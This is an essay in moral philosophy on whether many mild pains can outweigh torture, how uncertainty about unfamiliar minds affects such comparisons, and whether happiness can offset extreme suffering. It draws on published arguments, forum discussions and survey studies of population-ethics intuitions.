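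Critics often describe the spectrum in terms of heat. A day of burning at 500 degrees gives way to ten days at 490, then to a hundred days at 480, until we reach 10^45 days at 50 degrees. Vinding replies that a defender of a threshold doesn't have to name the temperature at which pain becomes unbearable, because temperature is the wrong thing to measure. An object at 200 degrees may cause no suffering if it touches you for a tiny fraction of a second, while a long time at 50 degrees would be agony. To compare agony with truly mild discomfort, we would have to divide the long burn into many brief moments that each felt no worse than uncomfortably hot.

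Vinding also denies that suffering must become unbearable all at once. Pain can be more or less bearable, and we can tell a clearly bearable pain from a clearly unbearable one without knowing exactly where one becomes the other. That is true, but it doesn't tell us how to treat the pains in between. If a barely bearable pain has some of the special weight of an unbearable one, we still need to know whether any number of pinpricks can outweigh it.

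The line is harder to draw if we vary duration as well as intensity. Bentham's Bulldog starts with a ten-minute pain and replaces it with 100,000 equally intense pains, each one second shorter. He repeats this step until every pain lasts one second, then replaces each with a slightly less intense pain lasting ten minutes. To stop this sequence, the defender has to say that losing one second, or a barely noticeable amount of intensity, makes more difference than 100,000 extra victims. I find this hard to believe in most cases. It is easier to believe if the final second is when a person breaks, but then the line depends on the person rather than the length of the pain.

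In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) describes a way to make the line less abrupt in "lexical" views, which apply the idea of superiority to bad things. In one example, three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but a single second is not. Enough stubbed toes can outweigh one second of torment, enough single seconds can outweigh two seconds, and enough two-second episodes can outweigh three seconds. Vinding gives similar examples in which three methods of torture or several kinds of distress become unbearable only when the victim feels them together.

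This view avoids a strict break between neighbours, but only by giving up independence. Suppose a million stubbed toes outweigh one second of torment. If we could replace each of the three seconds separately, three million stubbed toes would outweigh all of them, which Vinding's view denies. Giving up independence is quite plausible when one person has the three seconds in a row, since the third may be unbearable only because of the first two. It is much less plausible when three strangers have one second each. The first two strangers' torment doesn't make the third's feel any worse, so the view has the same problem as ceilings.

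Risk is a more serious difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog borrows an example from Michael Huemer in which we can either prevent everyone on Earth from painfully stubbing a toe or reduce one person's chance of being tortured by one in Rayo's number, which is so large that the reduction is practically zero. If torture is worse than any number of stubbed toes, and we multiply how bad things are by how likely they are, we have to choose the tiny reduction. Elif accepted a similar result in a comment on the essay. Elif would rather have a 10^-100 chance of preventing one second of the worst kind of pain than certainly prevent 10^100 years of the second-worst kind, provided that those years were made up of separate episodes. Defenders of this ranking could instead ignore extremely small probabilities, but would then have to say where the cutoff is.

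### Are all pains comparable?

Some people hope biology will show where to draw the line between minor pains and torture. Elif proposed that pain comes in about five levels, from background noise to a complete breakdown of the mind, and that each level is a different kind of state. On this account, a dust speck excites nerve fibres for light touch, and torture excites other fibres that respond to injury. But pinpricks excite some of the same fibres as torture. If the division is real, it separates torture from dust specks but not from pinpricks.

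In *All pains are comparable?*, Grilo (2026) argues that there are no such divisions. He can't believe that raising the temperature of hot water around your hand by 10^-100 of a degree could make your pain incomparably worse, and a long series of such changes leads from comfortable warmth to agony. He concludes that we can compare the intensities of any two pains, and that it would be better to warm slightly cold soil for enough nematodes (tiny worms) than to prevent a trillion years of human torture.

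A commenter, Alfredo, objected that small changes sometimes have sudden effects. A nerve cell either fires or doesn't, and a magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough. If agony begins like this, a tiny change in the brain could produce a new kind of pain. Grilo answered that a magnet weakens smoothly as it approaches the critical temperature. Even if its strength fell suddenly to zero, he added, we could still compare it before and after.

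I think Grilo is right that a sudden jump doesn't make two pains incomparable. But his conclusion about the nematodes also requires the badness of many pains to grow without limit. In the bounded case, no number of pinpricks outweighs torture, even though every pain and every total can be compared on a single scale. Grilo assumes there is no limit because he is a utilitarian who multiplies intensity, duration and probability.

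Grilo himself points out a different weakness. If we are only 99 per cent sure that each pair of neighbouring pains is comparable, we should be only about 0.004 per cent sure that pains a thousand steps apart are comparable. This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats the steps as independent, when whatever makes one pair of very similar pains comparable probably makes the others comparable too. It still gives us reason to be wary of long chains of steps that each seem almost certain.

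### Steps that are neither better nor worse

Perhaps we are wrong to insist on a verdict at every step. Just as no particular lost hair makes a man bald, there may be no particular step at which the pains stop outweighing those before them. There would be a range of steps where it is unclear whether things have got worse, which would explain why we can't find the break. But this explanation requires giving up the claim that every step definitely makes things worse, which is what made the argument attractive. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the badness of pain could be vague at all.

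Steps that are too small to notice don't help either. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a machine that passes electric current through him. The dial has 1,001 settings, and he gets $10,000 each time he moves up one. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always moves up, but at the top he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Norcross replies that some of the steps must make the man less comfortable, because he isn't screaming at the start and he is screaming at the end. The man may not be able to tell which steps these are, since we can be wrong about how two almost identical pains compare.

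A related proposal extends Parfit's idea of imprecise equality from populations to groups of sufferers, and treats some of these groups as incomparable. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz have argued that such proposals can block the spectrum argument, but only if the incomparability is radical, meaning that no number of extra victims could settle which group's suffering is worse. Most comparisons can be settled by a big enough change to one side. If two jobs are hard to compare, for example, tripling the salary of one will usually decide between them. But with radical incomparability, we might be unable to say that the agony of a trillion people is worse than the only slightly more intense agony of ten.

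Incomparability is also a poor guide to what we should do about Norcross's headaches. Most people who reject killing the innocent person think that we should let the headaches continue, and incomparability doesn't support that view. If an act is permissible only when it is at least as good as every alternative, both options would be wrong. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative is better, both would be permissible.

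### Whose pain can compete with torture?

Alex Voorhoeve, one of the main defenders of limited aggregation, proposes adding up many people's claims only if each claim is strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. Roughly, a smaller harm is relevant if a person could reasonably avoid it herself instead of saving a stranger from the greater harm. For example, a person may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, so enough people facing the loss of their legs can outweigh one death. But she may not let a stranger be tortured to spare herself a pinprick, so pinpricks don't count against torture, however many there are.

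A commenter in *Revisiting torture vs dust specks* reached a similar position by "counting people one at a time". The commenter thought that anyone who could save another person from fifty years of torture by accepting one dust speck ought to do it, and had little sympathy for people who would refuse. The argument is appealing, but it assumes that one person's speck is enough to save a torture victim. In Yudkowsky's case, all 3^^^3 people have to get a speck to save one person, so each speck contributes only a tiny share of the rescue.

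The same commenter admitted to having no good way to draw the line when the discomfort increases step by step. How much I would endure to save a stranger probably depends on how brave I am. Voorhoeve's test, which is based on what a person may reasonably refuse, is better, but it will still have to count one pain as relevant and a slightly milder one as irrelevant.

Limited aggregation also makes our choices depend on what else is available. In the trolley case, suppose that broken legs are relevant to death and headaches are relevant to broken legs, but headaches aren't relevant to death. Between the first two tracks, the driver should spare the million legs and let one person die. Between the second and third, he should spare the ten billion headaches. Between the first and third, he should save the life. When all three tracks are open, he needs a further rule, and any option he picks will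 conflict with one of his choices between two tracks. A defender of limited aggregation can accept this more easily than Temkin can accept a circle of values, because her view is about what we owe to people with competing claims and doesn't commit her to saying that the death is both better and worse than the headaches.

Each of these replies has drawbacks. If I had to choose, I would accept that enough pinpricks are worse than torture before accepting that an eleventh torture victim matters less than the first. I am less sure when the alternative is a threshold for unbearable suffering, because a person in that state can't see her pain as worth enduring for anything.

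### When the sufferers are unfamiliar minds

So far we have known how bad each pain is. Suppose instead that a creature reacts to a chemical in its pond, and we can't tell whether the feeling is like a pinprick or like torture. If we simply add pains, we are also unsure of the total. A million and one of these creatures would outweigh one human torture if each feeling is as bad as a pinprick, but if each is a thousand times milder, it would take over a billion.

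With real animals, the uncertainty can be much larger than that. In the discussion of his essay, Grilo assumes that an animal's welfare is proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power between 0.5 and 1.5. The total welfare of the nematodes in the world's soil, whether positive or negative, could then be anywhere from 0.0025 to about 900,000 times as large as that of all humans. For farmed shrimp, the range is from less than a millionth of the human total to more than a quarter. Another commenter pointed out that one could accept that all pains are comparable and still think that torture matters more in practice, because the experiences of nematodes or shrimp may be too mild to outweigh it despite their numbers.

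A threshold makes the result depend even more on what we don't know. If the creature's pain is bearable, no number of such creatures can outweigh one torture. But if there is even a one per cent chance that it is unbearable, and we take risks into account, preventing it takes priority over preventing any amount of bearable human pain. So someone who adopts a threshold to keep trillions of shrimp from outweighing a torture victim may still have to put the shrimp first.

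We would also have to decide what "unbearable" means for a creature that can't consent to anything. If it means that the creature would give up everything else to escape the pain, then a feeling no stronger than a pinprick could be unbearable to a simple creature that had nothing stronger to compare it with. If it means that the pain reaches a certain absolute intensity, we need the common scale that we don't have.

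If there is a ceiling on how much each kind of pain can add to the total, we have to decide which pains are of the same kind. The first few creatures to feel a pain add a great deal if it counts as a new kind, but almost nothing if it belongs with a familiar human pain that billions of people have already felt. The creature feels the same in both cases. Sorting pains by how closely they resemble human ones would therefore make likeness affect value again, though here the unfamiliar pain would count for more.

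The names we give the ends of a spectrum can also mislead us. Temkin suggested that there might be beings who could get from torture to a hangnail in about twelve small steps, much as we can get from red to violet. Their last life would then contain only 8,192 years of discomfort, which is easier to imagine than 32 million. Norcross replied by describing a creature whose worst pain is like our broken leg and whose mildest is like our sprained ankle. This creature might well cross its whole range in twelve small steps, but 8,192 years of a sprained ankle is clearly worse than two years of a broken leg, so it gives us no reason to doubt transitivity. The conflict with transitivity arises only when the ends of the range are as far apart as torture and a hangnail are for us.

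Suppose an alien can feel an agony that exceeds torture by as much as torture exceeds a pinprick. Someone who says that no number of pinpricks could outweigh torture, just because the gap in intensity is so large, should also say that no number of human tortures could outweigh one such agony. I doubt that many people would accept this. A threshold for unbearable suffering avoids this conclusion, because human torture and the alien's agony are both above it.

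## Can good experiences make up for bad ones?

The choice between torture and pinpricks involves only pain. Most lives and possible futures also contain pleasure, so we need to know whether pleasure can make up for pain and, if so, how much it would take.

When we call a day good on balance, we treat pleasure and pain as positive and negative amounts of the same thing, though a toothache doesn't feel like the negative of a delicious taste. Klocksiem (2010), in *Pleasure, Desire and Oppositeness*, explains that people who think pleasure and pain are two sensations have trouble saying why they are opposites, since it is hard to see how any two sensations could be opposites.

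It is easier to explain how good experiences could make up for bad ones if we look at how the subject reacts to them. An experience is pleasant if the subject likes how it feels and unpleasant if she dislikes it, with indifference in between. Moen, in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This allows for mixed feelings. If a widow laughs at a story during her husband's funeral, we can place her amusement on one side and her grief on the other. Either account gives an alien feeling a place on the scale, however strange it is in other ways.

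### Where is zero?

To weigh pleasures against pains, we have to know where the neutral point between them lies, and behaviour may not show this. Suppose a designer builds a conscious robot that collects litter. Each day's haul is poor, fair or good, and she chooses how each result feels to the robot. She could set the feelings at 0, 1 and 3, or at −1, 0 and 2. The gaps are the same, so the robot has as much reason to look for litter either way, and we couldn't tell from its work which set she chose. But only the second set makes it suffer on poor days. She could even choose 50, 51 and 53, so that its worst day was blissful. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* raises the question of whether such "gradients of bliss" could motivate an artificial mind, but leaves it open.

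We might learn more by letting the robot switch itself off for a day. If it would rather be unconscious than have a poor day, that day is probably worse than feeling nothing, just as people ask for a general anaesthetic because they expect surgery to be worse than feeling nothing. But this test can fail. An animal that passes out near a predator is likely to be eaten, so evolution may have made animals struggle to stay awake even in agony. We could know which of two experiences a very strange mind prefers without knowing whether either is good.

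Some philosophers deny that any experience can be better than neutral. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes some Epicurean views on which pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, a modern relative of these views, holds that an experience is bad only if it contains a craving for things to be different, and that a perfectly content state can't be improved. On this view, pleasure is valuable only because it removes or prevents cravings. A universe of dreamless sleep would therefore be as good as one full of ecstasy, and an alien's joy could be no better than its contentment.

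The best objection to tranquilism is that pleasure often comes to people who lacked nothing. A woman sitting contentedly in her garden hears a very good joke and laughs until she cries. She had no craving for the joke to satisfy, but her afternoon seems better for it. A tranquilist can answer that nothing was wrong with her afternoon before, and that we think otherwise because we crave pleasure ourselves when we imagine it. The first part is true, but something can get better even if nothing was wrong with it.

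### Is suffering stronger, or does it count for more?

If pleasures have positive value, people can still mean two things when they say that suffering outweighs happiness. One is that suffering can be more intense. An animal's feelings might range in intensity from −50 for its worst pain to 10 for its greatest pleasure. The other is that a pain of −10 matters more than a pleasure of 10. Either could explain why hardly anyone would accept an hour of torture for an hour of their favourite pleasure, but only the second is a claim about value.

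Shulman and Bostrom argued that evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers this irrelevant to minds designed for pleasure. He imagines "hedonium", computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. Evolution had to distribute pleasure and pain in ways that led animals to reproduce, whereas a designer of hedonium only has to maximize pleasure. Shulman therefore expects hedonium and dolorium to be equally efficient unless given a reason to think otherwise.

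A commenter, Gwern, argued that a body can go wrong in far more ways than it can go right, and that horrific pain is easy to produce by stimulating a nerve, whereas pleasure is hard to produce. Shulman answered that evolution connected pain to certain nerves because damage happens at a particular spot and is easy to detect there. Good things are harder for a body to identify, so their connections to pleasure are less direct. A designer wouldn't have to copy either arrangement.

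This is a good answer, but it only removes a reason to expect an asymmetry. Nobody understands how brains produce pleasure well enough to say what resources the most efficient pleasure would require. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's claims about efficiency and symmetry, doesn't dispute that somebody could produce beings that feel more pleasure and more pain than humans can. That is enough to make plausible the suggestion by Lila's critic that there could be joys as intensely good as torture is bad, but it also means there could be agonies far worse than torture.

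We also need to know what makes a joy and a pain equally intense. Shulman mentions a being's choices and the number of neurons involved as possible measures. If we go by choices, a joy and a pain are equal when a well-informed being would be indifferent between having both and having neither. Anyone who then says that the pain counts for more has to reject the way that being weighs the two.

### Does equally intense suffering count for more?

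Thomas Hurka has argued that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. The gap may also widen with intensity, so that a pleasant hour roughly makes up for a mildly unpleasant one, but an hour of ecstasy doesn't make up for an hour of agony.

Suppose that suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, and that a woman willingly accepts an hour of pain for seventy minutes of equally intense pleasure. On this view she has made her life worse, because it would take ninety minutes of pleasure to make up for the pain. But if she knew what both would be like and doesn't regret her choice, it is hard to say what she got wrong. A defender could apply the extra weight only when one person suffers and another benefits. That is more plausible, but the extra weight then reflects an objection to making one person suffer for another's pleasure, and it no longer shows that pain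 is worse than pleasure is good.

Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist who gives suffering greater moral weight than happiness, relies on a case from William James, who imagined millions of people living in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul, far away, lives in lonely torture. Most of us recoil from the bargain. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) discusses Ursula Le Guin's version, in which the happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. He thinks we object because the citizens wrong the child by using her, so our objection doesn't show how much her suffering weighs. He then imagines that the child lives in a distant country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her misery, but that the effort to rescue her would destroy that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify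 leaving her there. Mayerfeld reports that his intuition stays the same even when nobody uses the victim as a means. Neither man can prove the other wrong, but Mogensen's variation shows that much of our horror at Omelas may be about how its citizens behave.

### From many bad lives to one terrible one

Mogensen also gives an argument that doesn't depend on our reaction to any such story. It has two main premises:

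1. Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, would be worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many wonderful lives we add to a world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if these are only just not worth living.

He also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability, the principle that adding the same people to two populations doesn't change which is better. With these assumptions, the one-at-a-time replacements that turned weak superiority into strong superiority also work for bad lives. So if the first premise is true, one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

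By the second premise, adding any number of blissful lives makes the world worse if we also add enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion. One tortured life is worse than that trillion, so adding the blissful lives with one tortured life instead makes the world worse still. So no amount of bliss can make up for one such life. Without completeness, the argument shows only that no amount of bliss can make up for some number of tortured lives.

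Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and its most serious problem is what it implies about extinction. Someone will almost certainly live a tortured life in the future, so it would apparently be better if nobody else ever existed. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it. She could also say that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which outcome is best. The second reply gives a good reason not to destroy anything, but she would still believe that an empty world would be better.

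We could reject the first premise and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Anyone who thinks that enough pinpricks are worse than torture already has most of the reasons to accept this. Or we could reject the second premise, as Mogensen considers doing, and say that some lives are so good that adding them justifies adding any number of lives that are only just not worth living. If unfamiliar minds can have experiences far more profound than ours, they might be the best candidates for lives that good. But we would then have to approve of creating a trillion people who would have been slightly better off not existing, as long as we also created a few beings with extremely good lives.

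### Would you live through all of it?

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has argued that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it, and that a utilitarian can accept this. Utilitarians add up welfare, but they don't have to put it all into one number. They could total catastrophic suffering separately from everything else, rank futures by catastrophic suffering first, and use the other total only to break ties. This shows that the view is consistent. The writer then argues that it is true by describing an idealised chooser.

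Suppose you make no mistakes in reasoning, know exactly what every experience feels like, and care only about your own pleasure and pain. You must choose a future, and you will live through the life of everyone in it. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the future that is best for you is then also best overall. The writer would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture, no matter how much happiness followed, and doubts that becoming perfectly rational would change this.

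You can't ignore the victim in this example, because you are the victim. But we answer without knowing what the chooser knows. Hardly any of us have felt anything close to the worst torture, and nobody has felt the best possible bliss. The writer quotes people with cluster headaches, who describe pain so terrible that they think of killing themselves. We have no similar reports from anyone who has felt a joy equally far above ordinary happiness. Shulman suggested to a commenter that someone who had known both extremes would be less inclined to give suffering priority. He may be right, but that person might instead say that we have no idea how bad torture is.

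The writer also tries to avoid a sudden jump between suffering that happiness can offset and suffering that it can't. The happiness required grows without limit as suffering approaches a threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is at intensity 5 and a day of suffering at a lower intensity *s* requires *s*/(5 − *s*) days of bliss. At intensity 4, four days are enough. At 4.9 it takes 49 days, at 4.999 it takes 4,999, and at 5 no number of days is enough.

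The curve has no jump, but one of the replies in the comments shows that a problem remains. Compare these two futures:

- In the first, somebody suffers beyond the threshold for seventy years, and a trillion humans and a trillion pigs live happily.
- In the second, the same person suffers for one hour less, but all the humans and pigs suffer for their whole lives at a level just below the threshold.

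The second future contains slightly less of the suffering that nothing can offset, so the view seems to favour it. This is very hard to accept. The smooth curve doesn't help, because any finite amount of suffering below the threshold still counts for less than an hour above it. The writer suggested that crossing the threshold might feel completely different from the inside, but admitted that they had become noticeably less confident in the view. Another commenter pointed out that we could instead say it takes trillions of years of bliss to make up for one second of a cluster headache. That would lead to nearly the same choices in practice, and would still let us prevent two trillion lives of misery.

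### What people say when researchers ask them

In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it, and the least anyone would accept was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure instead went to many people for a minute each, all but one said no number of people would be enough. The sample was tiny, and the researchers asked what people would do, not which outcome is better.

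In one experiment in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), 474 Americans imagined a world in which people felt either as if they were falling in love or as if someone were torturing them. One group said what percentage of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it didn't. The other group imagined that everybody had both feelings at different times, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Both groups answered about 75 per cent on average, or three times as much happiness as suffering. But torture may be more intense than falling in love, and in that case someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering of the same intensity would also answer more than 50 per cent.

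The researchers then gave 356 other people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to 100 (the best bliss imaginable), and varied whether the happiness and unhappiness were mild or extreme. The last column below shows the percentage at which happiness and unhappiness would cancel out if "mild" meant 10 and "extreme" meant 100.

| Happiness | Unhappiness | Average percentage of happy people required | Percentage at which they cancel |
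|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72 | 50 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82 | about 91 |
| Mild | Mild | 65 | 50 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62 | about 9 |

No single extra weight for suffering fits these answers. When the happiness was mild and the unhappiness extreme, participants asked for less happiness than equal weighting requires, as if suffering counted about half as much as happiness. When the happiness was extreme and the unhappiness mild, they answered as if suffering counted about sixteen times as much. They may have thought mainly about how many people were happy and adjusted only a little for how happy those people were.

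A third experiment, with 278 people, is the best test of whether suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness. The researchers told participants that the feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the whole experience neutral. Participants still wanted 60 to 62 per cent happiness on average, about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51 per cent, and a large group, 37 per cent of participants, treated happiness and suffering as equals by answering 50 or 51.

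The asymmetry also disappeared when Caviola and colleagues changed the question. They asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. On a scale where 4 meant no change, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. In later experiments, participants even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised its average happiness. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* reasonably doubted whether philosophers should move towards opinions that seem inconsistent with one another.

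*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that the world's total becomes negative. Such a result depends heavily on which score we treat as having zero value. Respondents rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible), and the survey doesn't specify the score below which a life is no longer worth living.

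These judgements are an even poorer guide to joys that nobody has felt. A participant who reads about the best bliss imaginable can only imagine something like falling in love, perhaps more intense. If her answer partly reflects how strong human pleasures are, it won't apply to a mind whose pleasures are a hundred times stronger. Only the third experiment tried to remove this influence. It used mild feelings, because the researchers thought people could more easily imagine these as equally intense, so it doesn't show whether people would give extra weight to an agony exactly as intense as some unknown ecstasy.

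### A blissful future with ten tortured lives

Suppose a billion beings will live in bliss unlike anything human, with a welfare of 100 each, and ten others will live in torture, with a welfare of −10,000 each. We can compare this future with an empty one on three views.

| View | Blissful lives | Tortured lives | Compared with an empty world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric total | 100 billion | −100,000 | Far better |
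| Suffering counts three times | 100 billion | −300,000 | Far better |
| Nothing offsets torture | Can't make up for any torture | Ten lives beyond the threshold | Worse |

The first two views hardly differ here, since suffering would have to count a million times as much as happiness before the ten lives outweighed the bliss. The extra weight on suffering matters much more if we aren't sure that the billion beings are happy. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes how much happiness we think it takes to make up for suffering from how much of each we expect. Suppose we are 70 per cent confident that each being has a welfare of 100, but think there is a 30 per cent chance that we have mistaken agony for joy and each has a welfare of −100. On the symmetric view, each life has an expected value of 40, so we should still welcome this future. If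 suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the expected value is −20, and we should prefer the empty world.

On the third view, the empty world is better even if we are certain about the bliss. A commenter on the forum essay objected that a single victim, at any time in history, would then make the whole universe's existence regrettable. The writer accepted that such a world could be very bad, but argued that this is no reason to try to destroy ours, partly because nobody could prevent life from starting again and partly because the view might be wrong.

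But we seldom choose between a good future and an empty one. If the choice is between an alien future with ten tortured lives and a human future with eleven equally tortured lives, someone who thinks nothing offsets torture should prefer the alien future, even if the billion aliens feel only faint pleasure and the humans have all the humour and love they could want.
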